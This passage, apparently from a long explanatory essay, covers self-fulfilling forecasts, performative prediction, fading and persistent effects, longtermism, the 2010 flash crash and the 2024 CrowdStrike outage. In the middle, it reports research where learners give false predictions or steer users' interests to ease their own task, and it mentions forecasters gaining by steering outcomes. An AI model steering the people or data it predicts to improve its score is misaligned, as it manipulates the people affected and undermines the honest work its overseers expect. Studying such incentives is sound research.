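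Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, showed that the regress can end. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, give a simple version of the proof. Take an outcome that must lie between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote:

1. Every forecast leads to some outcome once people have reacted to it.
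2. If the forecast is 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast. If the forecast is 1, the outcome can't be higher.
3. Suppose that a small change in the forecast only ever makes a small change in the outcome. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the outcome then can't pass from above the forecast to below it without equalling it somewhere.
4. A forecaster who publishes the number at which they are equal will be right.

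There may be several such numbers. At Merton's bank, "hardly anyone will withdraw their money" and "everyone will" would each come true if depositors believed it. The proof also doesn't show how to find the right number. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

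The third step fails when people respond abruptly. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. An agency publishes the probability that there will be many cases. If that probability is above a half, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise the government does nothing and there are many. Every forecast the agency could publish is therefore wrong. If it matched each forecast to the previous outcome, it would alternate for ever between predicting many cases and predicting few.

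The suggested remedy is to forecast the outcome for each possible response, for example that there will be few cases if people distance and many if they don't. Both forecasts stay true after publication, as long as publishing them affects cases only through the decision on distancing.

### Retraining until the forecast comes true

In machine learning, the forecaster is a model whose adjustable numbers (its parameters) come from fitting past data. When the world changes, engineers usually retrain the model on newer data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes what happens when the model itself causes the change. It represents this effect with a *distribution map*, which gives the data that would result from using each possible model.

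Suppose that house prices in a town would rise by 1% a year if everyone expected no rise, and that each percentage point in the published forecast adds half a point, because buyers hurry. The rise then averages 1 + 0.5 × forecast. A forecaster who starts at 0 sees a rise of 1% and forecasts 1% next. The rise is then 1.5%, so the next forecast is 1.5%, and after that 1.75%. The forecasts approach 2%, which is correct once published. Changing the coefficient of 0.5 changes the course of retraining:

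| Coefficient | Forecasts after 0 | Correct forecast | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 2 | Approaches it from below |
| 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 | −2 | Moves ever further away |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | 0.67 | Approaches it from both sides |
| −1.5 | 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 | 0.4 | Swings more and more widely |

With a coefficient of 1.5, a correct forecast exists, but each round of retraining moves the predictions further from it. Price growth can't keep accelerating, though. If buyers' incomes capped the rise at 10% a year, retraining would settle on a forecast of 10%, which would also be correct.

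In general, whether retraining converges depends on three quantities. *Sensitivity* (ε) is how far the data move for each unit of change in the model. *Smoothness* (β) limits how much a change in the data or the model can change the slope of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. *Strong convexity* (γ) is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining changes the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the previous one did, so the model converges if ε is less than γ/β. In the house-price example with squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that the coefficient lies between −1 and 1. If the loss is not smooth or not strongly convex, or if ε is too large, retraining can fail to settle.

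### Learning and steering

Retraining converges to a *stable* model, the best one for the data that it produces. An *optimal* model has the lowest error after allowing for its effect on the data. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by a quarter of a point. The stable forecast is about 77%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal forecast is 90%, although the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which cuts the average squared error from 0.179 to 0.170.

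A forecaster can reduce error by fitting the data better or by making the data easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these *learning* and *steering*. A forecaster judged only on accuracy can gain by steering, much as a recommender that maximises clicks can gain by changing its users' opinions. When the data respond only weakly to forecasts, stable and optimal models are close together, so there is little to gain from steering.

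Stable models can also be very bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a toy problem in which retraining converges to the model with the largest error whenever the sensitivity is between half the threshold and the threshold. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves something similar about forecasts that match outcomes. A forecaster who may choose at random between predictions can always efficiently find a rule that matches outcomes on average, even if people respond abruptly to the predictions, but that rule may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

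Suppose, as an extreme case, that a bank fails with exactly the probability that a trusted forecaster publishes. Every forecast is then correct. A forecast of 50% gives the largest expected squared error, while forecasts of 0% and 100% both give none. A forecaster who aims only for accuracy therefore has no reason to choose 0% over 100%, even though depositors would strongly prefer 0%.

### Why the horizon matters

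A forecast for the next hour usually resolves before anyone can act on it, whereas a ten-year forecast can shape investment and policy. Some short-range forecasts also change their outcomes. Drivers may fill a road within minutes of a navigation service predicting that it will be clear, and Merton's bank lasted only two days. As with a rival's response lag, the effect depends on whether the audience can act before the outcome arrives.

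The original theory leaves out time, since using the same model always produces the same data. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the data also depend on their previous state. In one of its examples, the world responds gradually, as petrol sales did in the fuel-tax example. Suppose that a forecast of house price growth goes from 0 to 2% a year and stays there, and that the full response is for actual growth to rise from 1% to 2% a year. If growth closes 20% of the remaining gap each year, it reaches 1.2% after one year, 1.67% after five and 1.96% after fifteen. The forecast therefore has little effect on next year's prices but a large effect on prices in the 2040s.

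This kind of memory also makes retraining less likely to converge. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 + ε × previous outcome + ε × forecast, and retraining in every round converges only if ε is below a half. With ε at 0.6, raising the forecast by a point adds 0.6 to the next outcome, which is below the threshold of 1 that would apply without memory. But part of that increase carries over into the following round, so if the forecast stays a point higher, the outcome eventually rises by 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 1.5 points. Retraining in every round gives 1, 2.2, 3.64 and so on without limit. A study of one round would have underestimated the effect, just as a six-month trial of pricing software would have missed its effect on margins.

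Longer horizons also make it harder to learn by trial how people respond to a forecast. In the house-price example with a coefficient of 0.5, retraining takes seven rounds to get within 1% of the correct forecast. That is seven hours for an hourly forecast and seventy years for a ten-year forecast judged at the end of each decade. Meanwhile the world changes for other reasons. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models this by letting the distribution map vary over time, so even the best model keeps changing. A long-range forecast may still depend materially on its own publication, so the forecaster, who has almost no chance to practise, has to work out in advance how people will react.

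### How large the effect is

Evidence of this kind is hard to get because beliefs usually follow reality as well as shaping it. A bank that fails after a rumour might have been insolvent all along. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, counts a prophecy as self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome. The cleanest test is to change people's beliefs at random. In one experiment, listeners were more likely to download a song if they believed it was popular. Biggs regards experimental results as lower limits on the size of the effect, because an experimenter's false information is often less convincing than real information.

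One of the few measurements from a working market concerns search advertising, where a platform uses predictions to help decide which advert goes in the top slot. *Performative Power* (2022) uses a 2015 study by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who estimated that moving an advert from the second slot to the first adds 4.8 clicks per thousand searches, a 21% increase on the second slot's total of about 23. A prediction that puts an advert first therefore partly fulfils itself. The estimate covers a response that takes seconds, so it doesn't show how much years of recommendations change what people want.

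The effect of polls is less clear. Voters may move towards the leading party (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies differ on how strong each effect is. Where both occur, they partly cancel out, so a poll could change many votes but barely change the result.

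Field measurements are even scarcer for long-range forecasts, and much of the recent work tries only to detect the effect. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) looks for signs that a model's predictions are causing the changes in a data stream. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tests for the effect by intervening, which is more direct but hard to do with a national forecast that everyone sees.

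### Learners that shift their own data

A learning system may start steering outcomes without anyone intending it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied which training procedures lead to this. They call an incentive *hidden* if a behaviour would improve the system's score but training doesn't lead the system to adopt it.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each at that step is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and removes the other number's variance from the error at the next.

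In another test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. The discount factor is 0, so the agent is supposed to defect every time.

Learners given ordinary training almost always passed both tests, meaning that they ignored the future gain. But Krueger and colleagues also tried adding population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. These learners often gave the false prediction or cooperated with their future selves, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner was still short-sighted, but selection between them favoured those whose earlier behaviour had made their present task easier.

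Two control experiments separated the possible causes. In one, an outer layer of training rewarded the agent's total over several steps, and cooperation appeared only when there was more than one step. The other used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with a discount factor of 0 and no outer layer. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw cooperation following cooperation (worth 0) and defection following defection (worth −½), and it came to estimate about the same value for both actions.

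Krueger and colleagues then moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. This brought the unwanted behaviour, cooperation, close to its level in ordinary training, although it still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and replacement at every step.

The remedy did not work in a simulation of news recommendation, in which showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic and users leave if they dislike what they see. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate. Because some change was built into the simulation, the result concerns only how much the training procedure adds, and the size of that effect with real users is unknown. Still, a designer who relies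 on a discount factor of 0 or on short training episodes also has to check how the procedure chooses between versions of the system.

### Forecasts that move nothing

Most forecasts reach too few people to affect the outcome. If only one house buyer in a hundred read the forecast in the earlier example, the coefficient would fall from 0.5 to 0.005 and the correct forecast from 2% to 1.005%, so the forecaster could ignore the effect. But a single reader can be enough if that person controls the outcome. A petrol station owner who expects low sales one weekend and orders too little fuel will have low sales because the station runs out.

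Other outcomes, such as the orbit of Halley's comet in Merton's example, are the same whatever anyone predicts. An astronomer can forecast an eclipse a century ahead without affecting it, so a long horizon alone doesn't make a forecast change its outcome. Climate forecasts, however, can lead to policies that alter the weather, though Merton thought that only forecasts about human affairs could change their outcomes. Even an eclipse forecast strongly affects the price of hotel rooms in the eclipse's path, because visitors use it to decide where to stay.

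## Effects that fade and systems that settle

Nobody can change an eclipse. Given enough time, more ordinary outcomes can become almost as hard to change, because many disturbances die away or cancel out. If that were the general rule, a goal's outcome would depend on fewer present things as its horizon lengthened, and its causal footprint would narrow instead of widening. Two simple models mark the extremes.

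### A fading shock and Pólya's urn

Suppose a good review brings a café 100 extra customers a week at first, and that number falls by a tenth each week. After fifty weeks, 0.5% of the effect is left, or half an extra customer a week.

The second model is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The share of red balls settles because each new ball is a smaller part of the total, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. If the first draw is red, the expected final share is two thirds, and if it is blue, one third. Later draws don't tend to undo this, because the expected share after any number of further draws equals the current share.

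| When the disturbance happens | Share of a café shock left in week 100 | Effect of drawing red instead of blue on the expected share of red |
|---|---|---|
| Week or draw 1 | 0.003% | 33 points |
| Week or draw 10 | 0.008% | 8 points |
| Week or draw 50 | 0.5% | 2 points |
| Week or draw 100 | 100% | 1 point |

The café's trade depends mostly on recent events, whereas the share of red balls in the urn depends mostly on the earliest draws. After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls. If 60 of them are red, the final share will be within ten percentage points of 60% about 95 times in 100, however many draws follow.

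Even though effects fade, the café's business in week 100 still depends on events in the few months before it, so this part of its footprint moves with the date. The owner can stop worrying about today's one-off events, but can't yet know which later ones will matter.

### Attractors and basins

After any shock, the café's number of customers returns to the same level. That level is an *attractor*, a state or set of states that a system tends toward from many starting points. An attractor's *basin* is the set of starting points that lead to it. The long-run price of pallets, which went back to £8 after the boom, is another attractor. If a system has only one attractor, and every likely starting point is in its basin, the starting point eventually stops mattering, as it did in the networks that mix. The footprint shrinks to whatever determines where the attractor is, such as the price of timber.

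An attractor can also be a large set of states that the system keeps moving through. The atmosphere is roughly like this. Two model runs that diverge within weeks will still have about the same number of frosty mornings over thirty years. Climate consists of such frequencies and averages, which is why scientists can project it decades ahead even though they can't forecast next month's weather.

Once today's weather is no longer a useful guide, a well-calibrated forecast falls back on the climate's statistics. Between two and six weeks ahead, neither today's weather nor those statistics are reliable, and forecasters rely partly on things that change slowly, such as the ocean and sea ice. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) describes one set of tests in which models built for weather often did worse than the climate average after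 about ten days. A climate projection, the paper explains, estimates how the climate's statistics change when conditions such as greenhouse gases, aerosols and land use change.

Some causes therefore leave the footprint as others enter it. Today's humidity over the Azores affects next week's weather in Paris but not the average Parisian summer in 2080. Of the two, this year's carbon dioxide emissions affect only the summer average. That average has few physical causes, but emissions depend on power stations, car sales, elections and treaties, so a goal about it still has a very wide footprint in human affairs.

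We can also know which few things matter without knowing exactly how they matter. The historical record contains only one course of warming, during which the influences on climate changed together. Beucler and colleagues report that several AI climate models reproduced the main features of the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024. But some underestimated the warming trend, and the models disagreed when researchers raised or lowered sea-surface temperatures uniformly.

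### More than one attractor

Many systems lie between the café, which has one resting place, and the urn, which can settle at any share. Suppose a village shop with more than 40 regular customers can afford fresh stock, which attracts more customers until most of the village shops there. With fewer than 40, it has to cut its stock and loses customers until it closes. The shop has two attractors, thriving and closed, and the boundary between their basins is at 40. Merton's bank also had two, since depositors could stay calm or panic.

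If the shop has 80 customers, hardly any single event today will affect whether it exists in ten years, but if it has 40, almost anything might. Suppose the shop survives if it has more than 40 customers in one decisive week, and that chance moves the count by about five either way (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five). At 40 customers, one extra customer raises the chance of survival from 50% to 58%, and ten raise it to 98%. A lost bus service, a rumour about the milk or a week of snow could also be decisive. At 60 customers, one more or fewer changes the chance by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

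So the footprint of "the shop is open in ten years" shrinks to whatever determines which basin the shop settles into, though that can include many things while the shop is near the boundary. As with deliberately changing the weather, a villager who wants to influence the outcome needs a push that is large compared with chance effects, such as ten people promising to shop there every week.

### Ripples on a pond

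Moral philosophers have argued for over a century about whether effects fade, because the answer affects *consequentialism*, the view that the rightness of an action depends only on its consequences. If a small kindness today changes all of later history, a consequentialist seems unable to tell whether it was right. In 1903 G. E. Moore tentatively suggested that an action's effects end up as "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". In 1973 J. J. C. Smart compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. In a passage quoted in Norcross's *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, Smart says that we need to assume effects fade because we usually don't know whether remote consequences will be good or bad. This gives consequentialists a reason to want the assumption to be true, but it isn't evidence that effects do fade.

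Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, argues that it is false:

1. Someone stops to help an old lady across the road, so both of them reach every later point on their way home at a slightly different time.
2. They delay or hurry other people by a few seconds, who in turn affect others.
3. Some of these people will conceive a child that day. A few seconds' difference almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, and so a different child is born.
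4. Everything that this child does, and that the other child would have done differently, is a consequence of crossing the road. So are the effects on later generations, and the number of people affected grows with each one.

Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue against the idea that good and bad effects cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total after 100 effects is typically about 8 units from zero, and after 10,000 effects about 80. But the average per effect falls from 0.08 to 0.008, so cancelling does help someone whose goal concerns an average. It doesn't help someone whose goal concerns a total, which is what consequentialists usually care about.

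Greaves nevertheless thinks that people can ignore these effects when deciding what to do. There's no reason to suppose that helping the old lady leads to the better child and ignoring her to the worse one, or the other way round. If the two possibilities are equally probable, they add nothing to the difference in expected value. The dependence matters, but no one can use it to make a decision, as with a storm's dependence on a butterfly.

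James Lenman, whose paper in 2000 revived the debate, objected that this treats ignorance as if it were a probability of one half. The rule behind it can contradict itself. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you might give "red" a probability of a half, because the cover is either red or not, or a much smaller probability, because there are many colours. Greaves answers that the rule is far less of a problem than Lenman supposes, and that the book example fails because it divides the possibilities unnaturally. But she accepts that it is harder when there are specific reasons to expect good long-run effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, as there often are with large charitable programmes. In those cases, we can't assume that the effects balance.

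### If chance is real

The discussion so far treats the future as fixed once someone has acted. Shiller (2020), in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, asks what happens if some events are truly random, so that an action leaves open many futures with different probabilities. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a pack before a fair shuffle does not change the chance of drawing it afterwards.

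In another of Shiller's examples, one coin lands heads 98% of the time and another lands tails 98% of the time. Someone makes a hundred tosses, starting with one coin and switching coins whenever a toss goes against the current coin's bias. The result of the first toss depends almost completely on which coin came first. The hundredth toss matches the first coin's bias 50.8% of the time, so the choice of first coin changes that toss's chance of heads by less than two percentage points.

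Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose descendants is Hitler. Shiller accepts that the bandit's mercy was necessary for Hitler's birth. But it probably didn't change by much the chance of *some* genocidal dictator in the twentieth century, since so many random events came in between and the woman's descendants would have been no more inclined to tyranny than anyone else's.

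This agrees with Moore about chances and with Greaves about which particular people exist. It rests on the assumptions that random events are common and that ordinary actions have no lasting tendency in one direction. Shiller allows that some special actions do have such a tendency.

### The washing-out hypothesis

These special actions are the subject of a newer dispute over *longtermism*, the view that what we ought to do now depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) discuss a doubt they call the *washing-out hypothesis*, that the expected differences between our options shrink so fast over time that near-term effects matter most. They reject it as a claim about what actually happens, for reasons like those in the old lady's case. They think it is true of some decisions, but not all, as a claim about what people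 can expect in advance.

Their exceptions involve *persistent states*, conditions that the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. If one such state is better than another, and someone can change the odds of which comes about, the effect doesn't fade. Human extinction is their main example, and they suggest that an AI system in permanent control of civilisation could be another.

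How much this matters for a decision still depends on how many people we expect to live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on finding the remaining asteroids over 10 km across would add 300,000 future lives in expectation if we expect 10²⁴ future people, but 0.00003 if we expect 10¹⁴. Spending $100 on mosquito nets saves about 0.025 lives now.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney calculates how persistent a state has to be by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. One buys 10,000 years of healthy life through public health, which counts as one unit of value. The other raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years by p, which Tarsney sets at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. After the thousand years, an event may nullify the difference. Humanity might die out anyway, or, if it had died out earlier, another civilisation might have arisen in its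 place. If nullifying events happen at a rate of r per year, the probability that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

Suppose people stay on Earth and human life there is worth v = 600,000 units a year. The difference lasts 1/r years on average, so the second option is worth about p × v ÷ r, or 0.000000012 ÷ r. It beats the first only if r is below 0.000000012, or less than one nullifying event in 83 million years. If humanity spreads to other stars, the future's value grows with the number of stars, and the threshold rises to about 0.000135, or one event in 7,400 years. Tarsney's inputs are deliberately unfavourable to longtermism. If p were 10⁻¹⁰ and life in the solar system were worth a hundred times as much, the threshold without space settlement would be 0.006 a year. Allowing for uncertainty about r strengthens the case for longtermism, but on some plausible views of the world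 that case depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical gains.

Shiller's coins fit the same formula with a rate of about 4% per toss, because a 2% chance of changing coins is equivalent to a 4% chance of picking one afresh at random. The café fits it too, with a rate of about 10% a week. But the café's extra business shrinks a little every week, whereas Tarsney's difference stays complete until a single event removes it. The two can have the same expected effect at a given date, even though the café is certain to have a little extra business left and Tarsney's difference is either intact or gone.

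Tarsney also distinguishes the worry that nothing we could do would have a large lasting effect from the worry that we can't tell which actions would. The first concerns material dependence and the second usable dependence, and he finds the second far more plausible. Someone who knew the chances of every consequence could write a book of instructions for putting civilisation on a better course, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade people to follow them. An effect can easily persist without mattering. Someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly sure it will still be there in a million years, but it will make no difference to anyone.

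In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) claims that we can't be justified in expecting any present action to have a non-negligible good influence a billion years from now. If an effect has an even chance of surviving each century, its chance of surviving ten million centuries is a decimal point followed by three million zeros. Even if the risk of it disappearing fell to 1% per million years, only 0.004% of the original chance would be left after a billion years. He adds that it is easy to invent opposite stories, such as one in which humans die out and a gentler species lasts longer than we would have.

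Persistent states answer the first point only if the chance of leaving either one is very small. Early human extinction makes no difference to the distant future if humanity would have died out soon afterwards anyway. Extinction is hard to reverse, but the case for effects over a billion years also depends on how long a surviving civilisation would last, which nobody knows. Schwitzgebel's argument is much weaker over a thousand years, and he thinks many of the longtermists' practical proposals are sensible on that scale.

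### Evidence from economic history

Nobody can observe effects over a million years, but economists have looked for effects that last centuries. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, studied the *mita*, a system of forced mining labour that Spain imposed on parts of Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. She compared places on either side of the boundary around the area that had to send workers. Along the stretch of boundary she chose, towns on both sides grow the same crops and have the same ethnic make-up, according to MIT News. Household consumption is now about 25% lower on the mita side, and the share of children with stunted growth is about 6 percentage points higher.

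If the mita's effects had faded by 10% a year, only a few billionths would be left after almost two centuries. Dell (2011), in *Los efectos persistentes de la mita minera en el Perú*, attributes their persistence to patterns of land ownership and the provision of public goods, institutions that the mita had affected and that outlasted it.

Many other studies find that a place's distant past predicts its present. The economist Morgan Kelly suspects that some of these results are statistical accidents. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so a thousand villages provide much less information than a thousand independent observations would. Two things that both increase from south to north will also look related even if neither affects the other. Kelly's slides *Understanding persistence* (2020) cover 25 studies. In 14 of them, the main result was so strong that chance should produce it less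 than once in a thousand tries, and in six, less than once in ten million. Those odds are right only if the researchers accounted for the resemblance between neighbours.

Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, tested 27 studies by replacing the historical variable with *spatial noise*, random numbers generated so that nearby places get similar values. In most of the studies, the statistical model often fit better with the noise. When Kelly instead replaced the modern outcome with noise, the historical variable could still appear to explain it with high confidence. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, turned these ideas into formal tests that other researchers can use.

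Kelly's criticism weakens the evidence that effects persist but doesn't show that they fade. Comparing the two sides of a boundary, as Dell did, partly guards against broad regional trends, though neighbouring districts still resemble each other. Selection is also a problem, because researchers tend to start from a difference that exists today and look for its origins, so effects that vanished attract few studies. Even if all the published results were correct, they would show only that some effects last for centuries, not that most do.

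### Averages, equilibria and forks

Effects that fade or cancel out narrow a goal's causal footprint most when the goal concerns an average or a system with a single equilibrium. A petrol station owner who wants a reasonable average margin over fifteen years, on a road with steady traffic, can ignore one-off troubles such as roadworks. An owner who wants to maximise the total money in the bank can ignore less, because lucky and unlucky months may not balance out and the money left from them can earn interest.

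Neither process helps much when the goal concerns which of several lasting states comes about, such as which route the bypass takes. Before the council votes, the station's profit in fifteen years depends on whatever might sway a councillor. Afterwards it depends on the chosen route, and most of those influences stop mattering. A petition from the owner is worth organising before the vote but almost useless once the road is open.

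## Short deadlines in fast-moving systems

Suppose the council will vote on the bypass in thirty days, and the owner's petition passes from each household to its neighbours once per round. If a round takes three days, there is time for 10 rounds before the vote. If people share the petition online and a round takes seven hours, there is time for about 100. In general,

rounds = deadline ÷ time per round.

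On a square grid of households, a petition passed between neighbors can reach at most 221 households in 10 rounds of sharing and 20,201 in 100. With the vote thirty days away in both cases, sharing ten times as fast multiplies the petition's maximum reach by about 90. At the faster rate, the council would have to vote within 70 hours to limit that reach to 221 households.

If influence runs both ways along each link, the same counts also give the size of a footprint. One household's opinion on the day of the vote could depend on 220 others in the slow town and 20,200 in the fast one.

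A discount factor tied to calendar time has the same weakness. If a goal's rewards lose a tenth of their weight every three days, the radius for a 1% tolerance is 43 links with three-day rounds, as before. With seven-hour rounds, rewards lose about 1% of their weight per round, so the radius is 449 links.

The radius grows less if the influence of the network's starting state fades with each round rather than with elapsed time. If that influence fades by a tenth every round, the radius grows only from 21 links to 39, because the influence also fades faster in the faster network. If it fades by a tenth every three days however long a round is, as when people's tempers cool with time, the radius grows from 21 links to 224.

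### Twenty minutes in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large investor set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to protect its shares against a fall in the market. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, puts the contracts' value at over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished within 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the same investor had taken more than five hours.

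The program sold faster when trading volume rose, on the assumption that high volume meant plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, and each resale added to the volume. If a contract changes hands twelve times within a minute, the program sells 1.08 more contracts in the next minute. Above about eleven trades per contract, the selling can sustain itself even if no investor wants to hold more contracts.

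During the 2010 flash crash, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their own holdings, according to the final report by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the fall in futures prices to individual shares. Many automated systems then stopped trading, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from the shares' value moments earlier. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss and ended the day 348 points down.

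The market turned after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to read a screen, but a trading program that reacts in a thousandth of a second could react 5,000 times in that period and over a million times in the whole twenty minutes.

The market events of May 6, 2010 lasted less than an hour, but regulators took almost five months to explain them. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out twelve days after the events, and the final report followed on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

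How much of the crash one program caused is still debatable. Chilton thought there was no single culprit, since bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the market all day and buyers were already scarce. About 250 firms traded the futures between 2pm and 3pm, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, saying his large fake sell orders had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders.

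On any of these accounts, someone selling a few shares at 2:46pm wanted a fair price within seconds, but the material footprint of that goal included a stranger's hedge in a different market.

### One file and 8.5 million computers

The flash crash took many rounds, but the failure of July 2024 took only one. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software that watches for attacks and runs in the core of the Windows operating system. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, it sent customers a small file to help the software recognise a new attack technique. The file called for 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software looked for the twenty-first, it read memory beyond the end of the data, and Windows crashed.

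CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, it had crashed 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres.

The task was as narrow as a task can be, and it was over in minutes. Its effects went so far because the network had the shape of a star, with every customer's machine one link from CrowdStrike. On a star, a limit of one round confines nothing. (The petition would behave in the same way if the owner had every household's email address.)

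Traced from effect to cause, the same link widened the footprints of other people's goals. An airline that wanted its flights to leave on time that morning had a horizon of a few hours, but the outcome depended on a file from a company that most of its passengers had never heard of. The dependence was material but not usable, because the airline had no way of knowing that this file would be faulty and could only have prepared for failures in general.

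The failure spread in 78 minutes, but repair took much longer. Many machines crashed on every restart before they could download the corrected file, so someone had to go to each one, start it in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure.

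CrowdStrike's remedy was to send such files out in stages, starting with a small group of machines. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the computers that crashed and watched for trouble for an hour, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Staging gives the company time to respond before the file reaches every machine, but the remaining machines wait an hour longer for protection against the new attack.

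### A drop of pitch every decade

A funnel of pitch at the University of Queensland is at the opposite extreme. Pitch shatters under a hammer but flows extremely slowly if left alone. The physicist Thomas Parnell poured some into a glass funnel in 1927, let it settle for three years and then cut the stem so it could drip. Nine drops had fallen by 2014.

In the University of Queensland's pitch drop experiment, the date of the next drop is a distant outcome with few causes that matter, chiefly the pitch, the funnel and the room temperature. The first seven drops fell about eight years apart on average. After the seventh fell in 1988, the university installed air conditioning, and each of the next two drops took more than twelve years. The causal footprint therefore includes the decision to install air conditioning, but very little else.

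Counting rounds doesn't explain why. The air in the room exchanges heat with the air outside many times a day, so over twelve years there are thousands of rounds in which the weather could reach the funnel. The weather does reach it, but the pitch flows so slowly that a hot afternoon makes no visible difference. Only the average temperature over years matters, so the material footprint is a tiny part of the possible one.

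Engineers who seal up dangerous waste try to keep the causal footprint small over a very long time. Finland's Onkalo repository is meant to hold spent nuclear fuel in copper canisters more than 400 metres down, in rock that has barely changed for over a billion years. The weather, the economy and changes of government should therefore not affect whether the canisters stay shut. But the design can't stop people from forgetting what is there and digging, and over 100,000 years that may be the largest part of the footprint.

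All four combinations of horizon and footprint therefore occur:

| | Few material causes | Many material causes |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | A pot of tea in five minutes | A fair price for shares at 2:46pm on 6 May 2010; flights leaving on time on 19 July 2024 |
| Long horizon | The date of the next drop of pitch; canisters staying shut | A petrol station's profit in fifteen years |

This doesn't contradict the result that F(h), the set of possible causes within h steps, never shrinks as h grows. That result compares different deadlines for one outcome in one system, while the table compares different systems. Across systems, the deadline alone is a poor guide to the footprint, because systems also differ in the length of a round, in how many things one link reaches, and in whether effects shrink or grow along the way.

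A deadline that limits how far a task's effects spread today may stop doing so if the surrounding system speeds up, for example because of AI.

### The race to patch PHP

PHP is a programming language used by 69.7% of websites whose server-side language is known, according to Poireault's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026). In October 2026, PHP's maintainers fixed two flaws that could let an outsider take over a server. Most of the dates below come from the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

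| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
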